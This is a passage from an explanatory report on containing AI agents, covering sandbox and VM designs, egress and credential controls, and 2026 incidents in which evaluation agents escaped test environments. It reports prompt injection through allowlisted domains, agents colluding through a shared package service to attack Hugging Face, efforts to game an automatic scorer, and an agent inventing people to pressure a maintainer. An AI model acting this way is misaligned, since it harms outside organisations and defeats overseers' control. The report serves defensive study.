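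Anthropic also moved Cowork's local tool servers to the host. These are add-on programs that connect the agent to other software on the computer. Inside the guest, they were difficult to audit and tended to break when the machine was updated, and some needed access to programs on the host. The virtual machine does not confine these servers. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

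SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes keep the whole agent inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's reason for the move applies less strongly to them, because a programmer whose sandbox fails to start sees an error message and is only inconvenienced.

### What the host can no longer see

Many companies install security software on employees' computers that monitors which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. This software cannot monitor activity inside a virtual machine, because the isolation that protects the host from the agent also blocks the host's monitoring. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their tools showed none of the agent's activity. The tools showed the entire virtual machine as a single process.

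To compensate, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's events afterwards, but it concedes that these don't replace live monitoring. A security team can use the logs to reconstruct a data theft, but not to interrupt it. An agent with root access in the guest could also alter any logs that software there writes.

A circuit breaker has the same problem when the agent's loop runs on the host. The harness can count tool calls and read their results, but it does not observe what a command, such as a build script, does while it runs.

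The host still has some control. It can route all of the virtual machine's outgoing traffic through a proxy on the host, and Docker Sandboxes lists the domains that each sandbox has contacted. The host can also stop everything in the guest at once. In Firecracker, an operator can do this by killing the monitor process, whatever the programs inside are doing.

### Whether a virtual machine is enough

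In 2026, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits reported that a cyber-capable model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had escaped from an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote "It won't work" when introducing the result in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

Dinaburg himself concluded only that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough for such an agent, because it exposes too much code to attack. According to a passage from his report in the comments below Schneier's post, he also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the host through Linux kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. Dinaburg thought it might have escaped with more time, and he called Firecracker a substantially harder target.

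The comparison supports the case for small monitors, but it involved one model and a limited period. The frozen host also shows that an agent can do harm without escaping, since every other virtual machine on that server would have stopped too. Neither result is much evidence about the products on users' own computers, because the experiment did not include the monitor Docker wrote or the Apple virtualization software that Cowork and SideKernel use on a Mac.

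Critics of the broader claim object that models get through barriers only by finding and exploiting particular flaws, which engineers can also find and repair, increasingly with the help of the same models. A QEMU maintainer responded to Dinaburg's work in this way, linking to a fix for one of the flaws and saying that the outdated feature containing it should be removed. Each repair makes every updated machine safer, and removing an old feature also removes any undiscovered flaws in it.

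This argument is persuasive over the long run, but it is less useful to someone who must run a capable agent today. The agent needs only one unfixed flaw, and a repair helps only after operators install it, which they do not always do promptly. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, notes that OpenAI rebuilt a server after its own agents had misused it, but left unpatched a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

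Dinaburg recommended adding more layers of protection: giving agents fewer privileges, monitoring them actively, limiting their running time and starting each task in a fresh environment. A time limit reduces the number of attempts an agent can make, although it repairs no flaws. Extra layers help most when they do not fail together. Firecracker's jailer, for example, protects against a flaw in the monitor but not against one in the host's kernel, because the jailer and the monitor both depend on that kernel.

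Agents can influence each other without breaking out of their sandboxes if they all have permission to use the same service, so a stronger boundary would not solve this problem. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages (quoted in Willison, 2026). Green argues that e-mail, Slack or shared documents could serve the same purpose among agents that belong to different people, and that a hostile instruction could then spread from agent to agent like a computer worm.

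### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues from Imperial College London and Microsoft, 2026) assumes that the agent will take over its virtual machine, including the kernel, and that the host may be hostile too. It places the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor, the software that enforces the rules, in another. Both are confidential virtual machines, which means the processor protects their memory even from the host's kernel and hypervisor.

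The agent's machine has two connections to the outside, one for files and one for network traffic, and both lead to the supervisor's machine. When the agent tries to contact a website, the supervisor checks the address against the user's policy and opens the connection itself. The agent has only dummy credentials, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in requests to approved services. An agent with complete control of its own machine would still have to send every request through the supervisor.

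Airlock also restores some of the lost visibility. The supervisor's machine records file operations and network connections and sends the records to an external ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has stored its record. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor as well, the earlier records survive. They cover what passed through the two connections but not everything the agent computed inside its machine.

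The design needs a security feature of Arm processors that no commercial chip offered when Abdollahi and colleagues built their prototype. They checked that the prototype worked on an emulated processor and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the missing feature in software. On 12 agent tasks, with six runs of each, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and to 95.0 seconds with the ledger. As with gVisor, the wait for the model hid larger slowdowns. Throughput between the agent and its supervisor was 51 to 70% lower than when both ran in one machine. The prototype could be faster or slower on real hardware, although the researchers expect it to be faster.

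These experiments show that ordinary agents can work within the design at a tolerable speed. The case for its security rests on an analysis of the architecture, and no tests are reported in which a capable model tried to break it. The analysis assumes that the processor, its firmware and all the software in the supervisor's machine are sound. That software must interpret requests from a hostile agent, much as a monitor does, so a flaw in it could let the agent bypass the policy. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude misuse of services that the policy permits. If two agents may use the same package store, Airlock can record that they connected to it, but it does not stop them from exchanging instructions there.

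## What a working sandbox still lets through

An agent needs connections outside its sandbox to do its work. To repair auth.ts and deliver the fix, it has to query its model, download software packages, edit files and send the result to the team's code repository. A permitted channel is any path across the sandbox's boundary that the operator leaves open because the agent needs it for its task. Harm can come through a permitted channel even when the isolation works as intended. In a sandbox escape, by contrast, code gains access that the operator meant to deny.

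Anthropic warns in its guide to isolating Claude Code that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. Giving the agent its own kernel does not change this. The connection to the model also carries data out, with or without a sandbox, because it sends the user's prompts and the files Claude reads to the model's provider.

### Network destinations

Operators usually control outbound traffic with an allowlist of domains. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox checks each requested server's name against this list. By default it does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot inspect what a command sends. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can make data theft possible. The proxy also relies on the name that the program supplies, so hostile code may be able to reach a server that is not on the list.

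Useful allowlists are often long. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that the agent in the cloud version of Codex has no internet access by default. A user who turns access on can choose a ready-made allowlist of about 70 domains, called "common dependencies". The list saves trial and error, but it includes github.com, gitlab.com and azure.com, where anyone can open an account and store data. Users can also restrict the agent to the types of web request that normally only retrieve information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent could still put a little data in the addresses it requests.

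An outside report to Anthropic showed that an attacker can steal files through an approved domain even when the sandbox works correctly. Claude Cowork's virtual machine had to allow traffic to api.anthropic.com because the product cannot function without it. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

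When Anthropic put api.anthropic.com on the allowlist for model queries, it also allowed file uploads to any customer's account. The company had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it now treats each entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach at that address.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its own service and accepts only requests with the session's token. The agent can therefore no longer use someone else's key to upload files to that person's account. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent.

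The check runs in the virtual machine because requests from the session can be identified only there. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's. However, an agent that gained root access in the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, makes a similar check outside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's router removes any credential the sandbox sends with a model query and adds the operator's own.

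Both solutions work because each session has exactly one correct account. Access to a site like GitHub is harder to restrict, since an agent may have good reasons to read code from hundreds of accounts.

### A harmful request from the user

Data also left through an open path in Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which Claude Code sent out an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably that prompt worked. Claude could be more or less susceptible to other phishing attempts. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

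The user had supplied the instruction, so only limits on file access or egress would have stopped the theft. The agent did not need the credentials, so the employee could have withheld them without affecting its work. It does need the project's files, and only egress control can stop those from being sent out. Egress control fails when the destination is on the allowlist, as in the Cowork case.

After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

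### Credentials that stay outside

Sometimes the agent needs a credential, such as a GitHub token to submit its fix. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent with direct access to the token can reveal it as well as use it. Anyone who has the token can use it, so a single leak gives a stranger the same access. The paper proposes allowing the agent to perform a narrow action instead of giving it the token.

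The simplest protection is to remove the secret before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, cloud Codex does this by making secrets available only during setup, when scripts install the project's components. This works for a password to a private component library, but not for a token that the agent needs at the end of its work.

Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source system that lets the agent use a credential without holding it. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The only exits are a few connections to software on the host, where a separate program, the signer, applies a policy to commands, network connections and file changes and keeps a signed record of its decisions. A GitHub token is used as follows:

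1. The operator stores the token on the host and ties it to one destination, api.github.com, and to one header, a labelled field in a web request. Here it is the field for login details.
2. Inside the microVM, the agent's programs see a random placeholder instead of the token.
3. A program sends a request to api.github.com with the placeholder in that header. The proxy on the host looks up the server's address, refuses it if it belongs to an internal system, and asks the signer for a decision.
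4. If the signer agrees, the proxy swaps in the real token and forwards the request. The record lists the token's name and the destination, but never the token itself.
5. The proxy removes the token from the reply in case the server repeats it.

If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. By default, the proxy does not decrypt connections to servers that have no credential tied to them, so a placeholder could leave that way, but it would be useless to whoever received it.

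Ghosh's whole system passed all 13 scripted checks he ran on real hardware. In one, a test server received the real token while the microVM held only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked a request with the placeholder in the wrong header. Each check covered one representative case. Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input, and found nine faults, all since fixed. Six were in the egress proxy. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the record showed the right one. The part that failed at Anthropic was also a custom proxy, so newly written egress code probably deserves the closest scrutiny.

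Nobody has tested Tracekit Box by telling a capable agent to escape from it, and Ghosh has not measured the system's speed. The current version runs Firecracker without its jailer. The signer covers commands that the operator starts in the microVM, but not the programs those commands launch.

Ghosh also acknowledges that the system controls which servers the agent may contact but not what the agent sends them. Some permitted servers forward requests to other sites. A download service for the Go programming language, for example, fetches components from whatever site the request names, so an agent could use it to send project data to a site of its choice. The only remedy Ghosh offers is to permit fewer servers.

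Commercial products also offer placeholders, and how well these protect credentials depends on the settings. Docker's *Manage credentials* lists six domains to which Docker Sandboxes can send a user's GitHub token, including one where people publish snippets of text. An optional setting passes some login tokens into the sandbox unmasked. According to Anthropic, if a Claude Code user hides a credential without naming its destinations, the proxy adds it to requests to every domain on the allowlist.

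Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar product made by their own company, Corvic AI, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. All 16 probes gave the expected result. Code in the sandbox could use a GitHub credential but could not find it in its own environment, and unrelated websites did not receive it. One connection to another service failed because its settings put the credential in the wrong part of the request, but nothing leaked.

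Kenney and colleagues also used their own judgement to rate eight threats with and without the product, on a scale that runs to 25. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the rating for a credential with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The smaller drop makes sense because a token that can delete a repository can still delete it when a proxy holds the token.

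To prevent that kind of misuse, the proxy has to check the action as well as the destination. Anthropic does this for Claude Code on the web. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with the company's Git proxy. When the agent pushes changes to GitHub, the proxy checks that they are going to the configured branch before it attaches the real GitHub token. This is close to the narrow action that Jin and colleagues have in mind, but someone has to write such a check for every service the agent uses.

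### Project folders

A mount makes a folder on the host available inside the sandbox. A read-only mount lets the agent read the files but not change them. This works well for reference material, but the agent can still leak what it reads, and a coding agent needs write access to repair files. Cowork has an option to allow writing but block deletion, but an agent can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

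Another approach is reviewed write-back, in which the agent edits a copy and its changes reach the real project only after a check. Tracekit Box leaves the project's Git history and known types of credential file out of the copy. At the end of the job, it saves the agent's work as a patch, which lists the changes to each file. The signer decides on every file before the system writes any of them, and the user must explicitly allow changes to sensitive files, such as those that control automatic builds. If writing fails partway, the system reports which files it has changed but does not restore them.

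GitHub uses write-back for agents that run automatically on its platform. *Under the hood* (GitHub, 2026) lists "stage and vet all writes" among four security principles. According to GitHub, the agent has no secrets and has read-only access to the repository. It submits proposed changes, and a separate job with limited permissions applies them after automated checks.

Write-back protects well against deletion because the original files stay intact until a person or program accepts the patch. It protects less well against a falsified test, which looks like any other edit. Tracekit Box's records can prove which changes the signer allowed, but not that the code is correct. A person who reviews one patch per job instead of dozens of prompts should have less approval fatigue. But the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied approved more of the agents' code over time and commented on it less.

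### Files that other programs run later

An agent that can write to a project folder may also be able to affect programs outside the sandbox. Code editors and version-control tools run with the user's full access and automatically read settings and scripts from the folder. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel reproduced sandbox escapes in four coding products for the company Pillar Security. They reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (July 2026) that in nearly all of these escapes, the agent left the sandbox intact and wrote something that trusted software outside it later used.

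The usual defence is to make such files read-only, even inside a writable folder. Claude Code protects its own settings, Git's automatic scripts and the settings of common code editors. Codex protects its own settings and the whole folder where Git keeps a project's history. Protecting the whole folder is safer but less convenient, because Git has to write to it whenever the agent records a finished change.

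Lists of protected files can have gaps. Anthropic also offers its sandbox as a separate tool that can enclose all of Claude Code, but on Linux this tool lists the files to protect when it starts, so the list omits those in any project the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic advises users to review the writable folders after an unattended run. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for approval when an agent changes files that trigger automatic actions and, where possible, running the programs that use those files under the agent's own restrictions. The second measure is more reliable because it does not require anyone to list every dangerous file.

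Claude Code itself was once such a trusted program. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's files trigger code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing those files.

Read-only rules also cannot cover the code the user asked for. The agent needs write access to auth.ts to repair it, and the user will eventually run the repaired file outside the sandbox.

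### The channels of one coding task

If the agent repairing auth.ts has to install a missing component, run the tests and push the fix to GitHub, it needs at least seven channels.

| What the agent needs | What else the channel permits | A published restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A connection to the model's provider | Uploading project files to a stranger's account | Claude Cowork's proxy accepts only the session's own token |
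| Access to a package service | Sending data out, or bringing hostile code in | Cloud Codex installs components before the agent starts, then takes it offline |
| A GitHub token | Leaking the token to someone who can use it elsewhere | Tracekit Box keeps the token on the host and adds it only to requests to the chosen address |
| Permission to push to GitHub | Changing other branches of the project | Claude Code on the web allows pushes only to the current branch |
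| Read access to the project folder | Reading passwords that someone left among the files | Tracekit Box leaves known types of credential file out of the agent's copy |
| Write access to the source code | Deleting or falsifying code | Tracekit Box returns the changes as a patch, and the signer decides on each file |
| A folder that also contains settings and scripts | Causing programs outside the sandbox to run the agent's code | Claude Code and Codex make many of these files read-only |

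An operator who wanted all seven restrictions would have to combine features from different products, and some of the restrictions would interfere with the agent's work. For example, if Codex goes offline after setup and the tests then show that another component is missing, the agent cannot download it. The operator has to add it to the setup script or reopen the network.

The package service remains risky even with the restriction, because a malicious package installed during setup is still there when the agent starts work. Pushing to GitHub is even harder to make safe. If the project is public, anything the agent pushes to its permitted branch is visible to everyone, including text copied from private files. To the Git proxy, this would look like a push to the correct branch with a valid credential. Anthropic says the same of data theft through tools in general, where the log shows only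 a successful, authorized request.

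## When a sealed environment was not sealed: the evaluation incidents of 2026

Between January and July 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real people and organisations over the internet. In these tests, an agent has to break into a target machine, usually one belonging to a made-up company, and retrieve a piece of text called the flag. To measure the most a model can do, the testers switch off the filters that block hacking in released products, so the test environment becomes the main protection for people outside the test.

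The environments failed in different ways. Anthropic thought its agents had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct connections, but the agents got out through a service that supplied software packages. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not foresee that they would use it against real people.

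### Open by mistake

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic responded by searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

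An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither checked every connection beforehand or monitored the logs in real time. The prompt made the problem worse by falsely describing the environment as a simulation without internet access and setting no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Cybersecurity tests often include realistic-looking companies, so a real website did not seem obviously out of place.

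In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The original search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and the agent missed a group whose environments also turned out to be online. Anthropic discovered the group in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review. A wider scan then covered about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

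| Model | Why it left the exercise | What it did to real systems | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | It had accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took administrator access to a stranger's machine and read one person's private information | The token budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and in one run deleted a user's account | In the most aggressive run, the company's server stopped responding |
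| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It tried to reach its target through PyPI, the public store of Python packages | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model (one run) | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

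Token and time limits ended two of these runs. No person or monitor stopped any of them, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic at first blamed the set-up more than the models, because Claude's written reasoning often described the internet as simulated. The company has since withdrawn part of that judgement. Researchers took the results of the commands Mythos 5 had run and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies classed 79% of the results as signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the run.

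The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the evidence more often but went ahead about as often as before. It dropped its original plan to publish the package only when it was shown a line of output with an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. A truthful prompt would probably have helped, but the false prompt does not fully explain the model's behavior.

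Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and assumed it had permission to attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, though Anthropic first took this as an encouraging sign. In replays from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, OpenAI, another Irregular customer, disclosed that Irregular had mistakenly given some of OpenAI's models internet access too, and that those models had hacked a real target.

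### Sealed except for one service

The agents in OpenAI's main incident were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a software flaw. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without a direct internet connection, but it could install software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted on its internal network. Artifactory could fetch files from the internet, and many agents shared one login to it. OpenAI's network rules therefore had the same weakness as the allowlist in Claude Cowork. Both approved a destination without limiting what an agent could do there.

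Agents misused Artifactory both to reach the internet and to leave messages for agents in other sandboxes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used Artifactory as a message board between 8 and 13 July in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of the warnings and the company's decisions.

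| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access. | No response reported |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
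| 5 July | Artifactory had failed under the agents' traffic the night before. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began blocking the flaw |
| 7 July | A rebuilt Artifactory was in use. | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory again and started a new message board. | Nothing until 19 July |
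| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production workers and copied four private code repositories. | Nothing until 19 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in. | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
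| 20 July | Credentials among the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. | Blocked ExploitGym completely, cut the sandboxes off from Artifactory and informed Hugging Face |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The responders understood it well enough to identify both the message board and the route through Artifactory, so the failure was the decision to let the run continue.

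On 5 July, OpenAI responded much as it would to an ordinary server break-in. It blocked the flaw and rebuilt Artifactory, but agents could still reach the new server, and the new server could still reach the internet. The leaders responsible did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. Agents got out through Artifactory again just under two days after the repair.

On 9 July, OpenAI's block on direct connections stopped an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then went through Artifactory instead.

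In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first halts, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store and took over a server through a publicly known kernel flaw. OpenAI has since tightened its rules for halting runs. It concedes that some of the early warnings could have triggered an earlier response, though warnings are always easier to recognise in hindsight.

OpenAI describes the agents as attacking Hugging Face to look for the solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce correct flags without solving the tasks, but they assumed that the scorer would also check their method, and they wanted to get around that check. As far as METR could establish, the scorer did not check their method.

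METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could examine only the dates that OpenAI set. Their counts are approximate because they had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and delegated much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Opened on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. The agents worked inside virtual machines, and none tried to break out of them. AISI had given them open internet access, although it used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

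In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

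The harmful activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and within about an hour staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Once alerted, AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did, but the alert came three days late and from general security monitoring, because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

The sandbox worked as AISI had configured it. The failure was in AISI's decision to allow open internet access, a risk it had accepted with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

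### Unsolvable tasks and long runs

Many of these agents left the exercise after the intended route had failed. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, some of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark's tasks cannot be exploited at all, which its developers had not intended. An agent given such a task has no honest way to succeed, and OpenAI had trained the main model in the incident to be highly persistent. Some of the 198 tasks may be extremely hard rather than impossible.

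Longer running time also increased the risk. OpenAI allowed some agents to produce far more reasoning text than its products permit, and agents with a larger allowance were more likely to join the message board. This effect is hard to separate from that of the unsolvable tasks, because an agent stops once it solves its task, but one that cannot solve it may use its whole allowance and have more time to find a way out.

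Anthropic's incidents fit the same pattern. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. Two other agents lost their targets. One of them, the early version of Opus 4.6, tried to quit, but an error in the harness had broken the command for ending the task. The agent tried to quit seven more times.

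A later experiment suggests that a working way to quit would have helped. Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the research model's run with an added instruction saying it could quit without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model always quit within four turns when the replay started at its discovery that the target was gone, but in 40% of cases within ten turns when the replay started later, while it was working out whether the internet was real.

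Impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI found another cause in its training, where some tasks had also been faulty and models had earned rewards for getting around the obstacles by forbidden means. This behaviour became more common over the course of one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident.

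### Repairs to the test environments

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside a virtual machine. That alone would not have blocked the July escape route, because a virtual machine connected to Artifactory has the same route out. AISI's agents were already running in virtual machines.

OpenAI's changes to the network address the cause more directly. Two independent layers now restrict traffic, one at the sandbox and one across the server cluster, so a single mistake or break-in should not open a path to the internet. OpenAI also bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet through other services, except for a controlled store of saved web content that some runs need. Removing Artifactory from the environment was probably at least as important as adding the second layer, since both layers might have let traffic through to it.

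Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The company now asks outside evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed. It also asks them to have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

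Testing whether the agent's own container was online would have exposed the error in the Opus 4.7 runs, but not the one in the research model's run, where the target machines had the open connection. The check therefore has to cover every machine the agent can reach. Such errors seem easy to make. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the sandbox.

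Anthropic also tells evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding a similar check. Confirming this is difficult for a benchmark like ExploitGym, because even experts cannot always tell whether a flaw is exploitable. A check before the run also cannot catch a target that breaks during it, as happened in two of Anthropic's incidents. A reliable command that lets the agent give up would help in both situations.

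Prompts should now state which targets and actions are permitted, and they should phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the agent no guidance.

Anthropic's replays give this advice some support. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when there were three turns in between. The model had already gone astray when these replays began, so a limit in the original prompt might work better. But the real run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and an instruction given at the start might lose its effect over that many.

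All three organisations are also adding monitors that can intervene during a run. Anthropic's monitor already ends the task when an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online.

### What the incidents show about failure rates

Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12. Neither figure is the probability that an agent with a way out of its sandbox will attack someone. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have reached the internet but does not report how many agents actually had a connection.

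All of AISI's agents had internet access, but they were attempting one difficult challenge, sometimes with a faulty prompt. Their runs also influenced each other, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. This problem is much worse in OpenAI's case, where hundreds of agents worked together, so treating each agent as a separate trial would be misleading.

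Harm was more likely in these evaluations than in ordinary use because safeguards were missing and the task was to break into computers. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall by more than 99% when they ran with Codex's harness and standing instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their product safeguards would have caught much of the behaviour. The published counts could still be too low, because Anthropic's first search missed an incident and victims did not always notice the intrusions.

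Simulations allow many more trials but introduce their own bias. Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever the models did serious harm, they had correctly described the situation as at least partly fake. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

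The missing safeguards matter less for the lessons about containment. Filters might stop an agent from using an open connection or a package server that relays requests, but they do not close the opening, so an agent in an ordinary product with every filter switched on could still reach it. None of the three organisations reports how many of its environments had such an opening, so the incidents do not provide a failure rate for sandboxes either.

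## Endless loops and the limits that end them

In two of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, only a token or time limit ended the run. Such limits are the simplest circuit breakers. Programmers mostly add them for a more mundane reason, to stop agents that loop endlessly and run up a bill. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues call this an infinite agentic loop, and they found code in 47 public projects that allows one.

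### What makes a loop infinite

Hou and colleagues define an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective limit. A feedback path is a route through the software in which the result of some steps triggers those steps again. Costly actions include model queries and tool calls. State-growing actions add to the data the program keeps between rounds, usually the message history.

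The definition depends on what the code permits, not on how well a particular run is going. Suppose the agent repairing auth.ts edits the file and reruns the tests fifteen times. If the code limits it to 50 turns, this is legitimate repetition, even if the agent makes slow progress or none. Code that sets no limit has the flaw even if the agent succeeds on its second attempt.

An ordinary programming loop, such as one that processes each line of a file, ends when the data runs out, and a programmer can usually confirm this by reading the code. An agent's loop may end only when the model writes a certain kind of reply, a tool succeeds or another agent approves the result, and the code guarantees none of these. The loop can also be hard to spot because many programmers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop and lets them connect steps by configuration. In an example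 from LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, one line links step A to step B and another links B back to A, which creates an endless cycle even though the program contains no loop statement.

### A loop that the model controls

The main example in the study comes from bisheng, an open-source project. Part of its code handles queries to models from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, and works as follows:

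1. The code sends the message history to the model.
2. The reply includes a label that gives the reason the model stopped writing. One possible reason is that it wants to use a tool.
3. If the model requested a web search, the code adds the model's message and a tool message to the history.
4. If the label shows that the model wanted a tool, the code returns to step 1.

The loop normally ends when the model stops requesting tools. But the code has no limit on time or on the number of requests, so nothing ends the loop if the model keeps searching. Its break command only exits the inner loop, which goes through the tool requests in a single reply. So if the model requests a tool other than search, the code queries the model again without adding anything to the history.

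An outsider could exploit a loop like this. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot change the code but can supply documents, web pages or requests that keep the agent calling tools. The operator would pay for the queries, and other users might find the service too busy to respond.

### What each kind of bound misses

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a framework for building agents, defines a turn as one model query plus any resulting tool calls. A turn limit therefore caps the queries but not the tool calls. TanStack, whose framework has a similar limit called *maxIterations*, notes that one turn can contain many parallel tool calls and recommends a separate budget for them. An agent limited to 10 turns could still send 500 e-mails if it sent 50 per turn.

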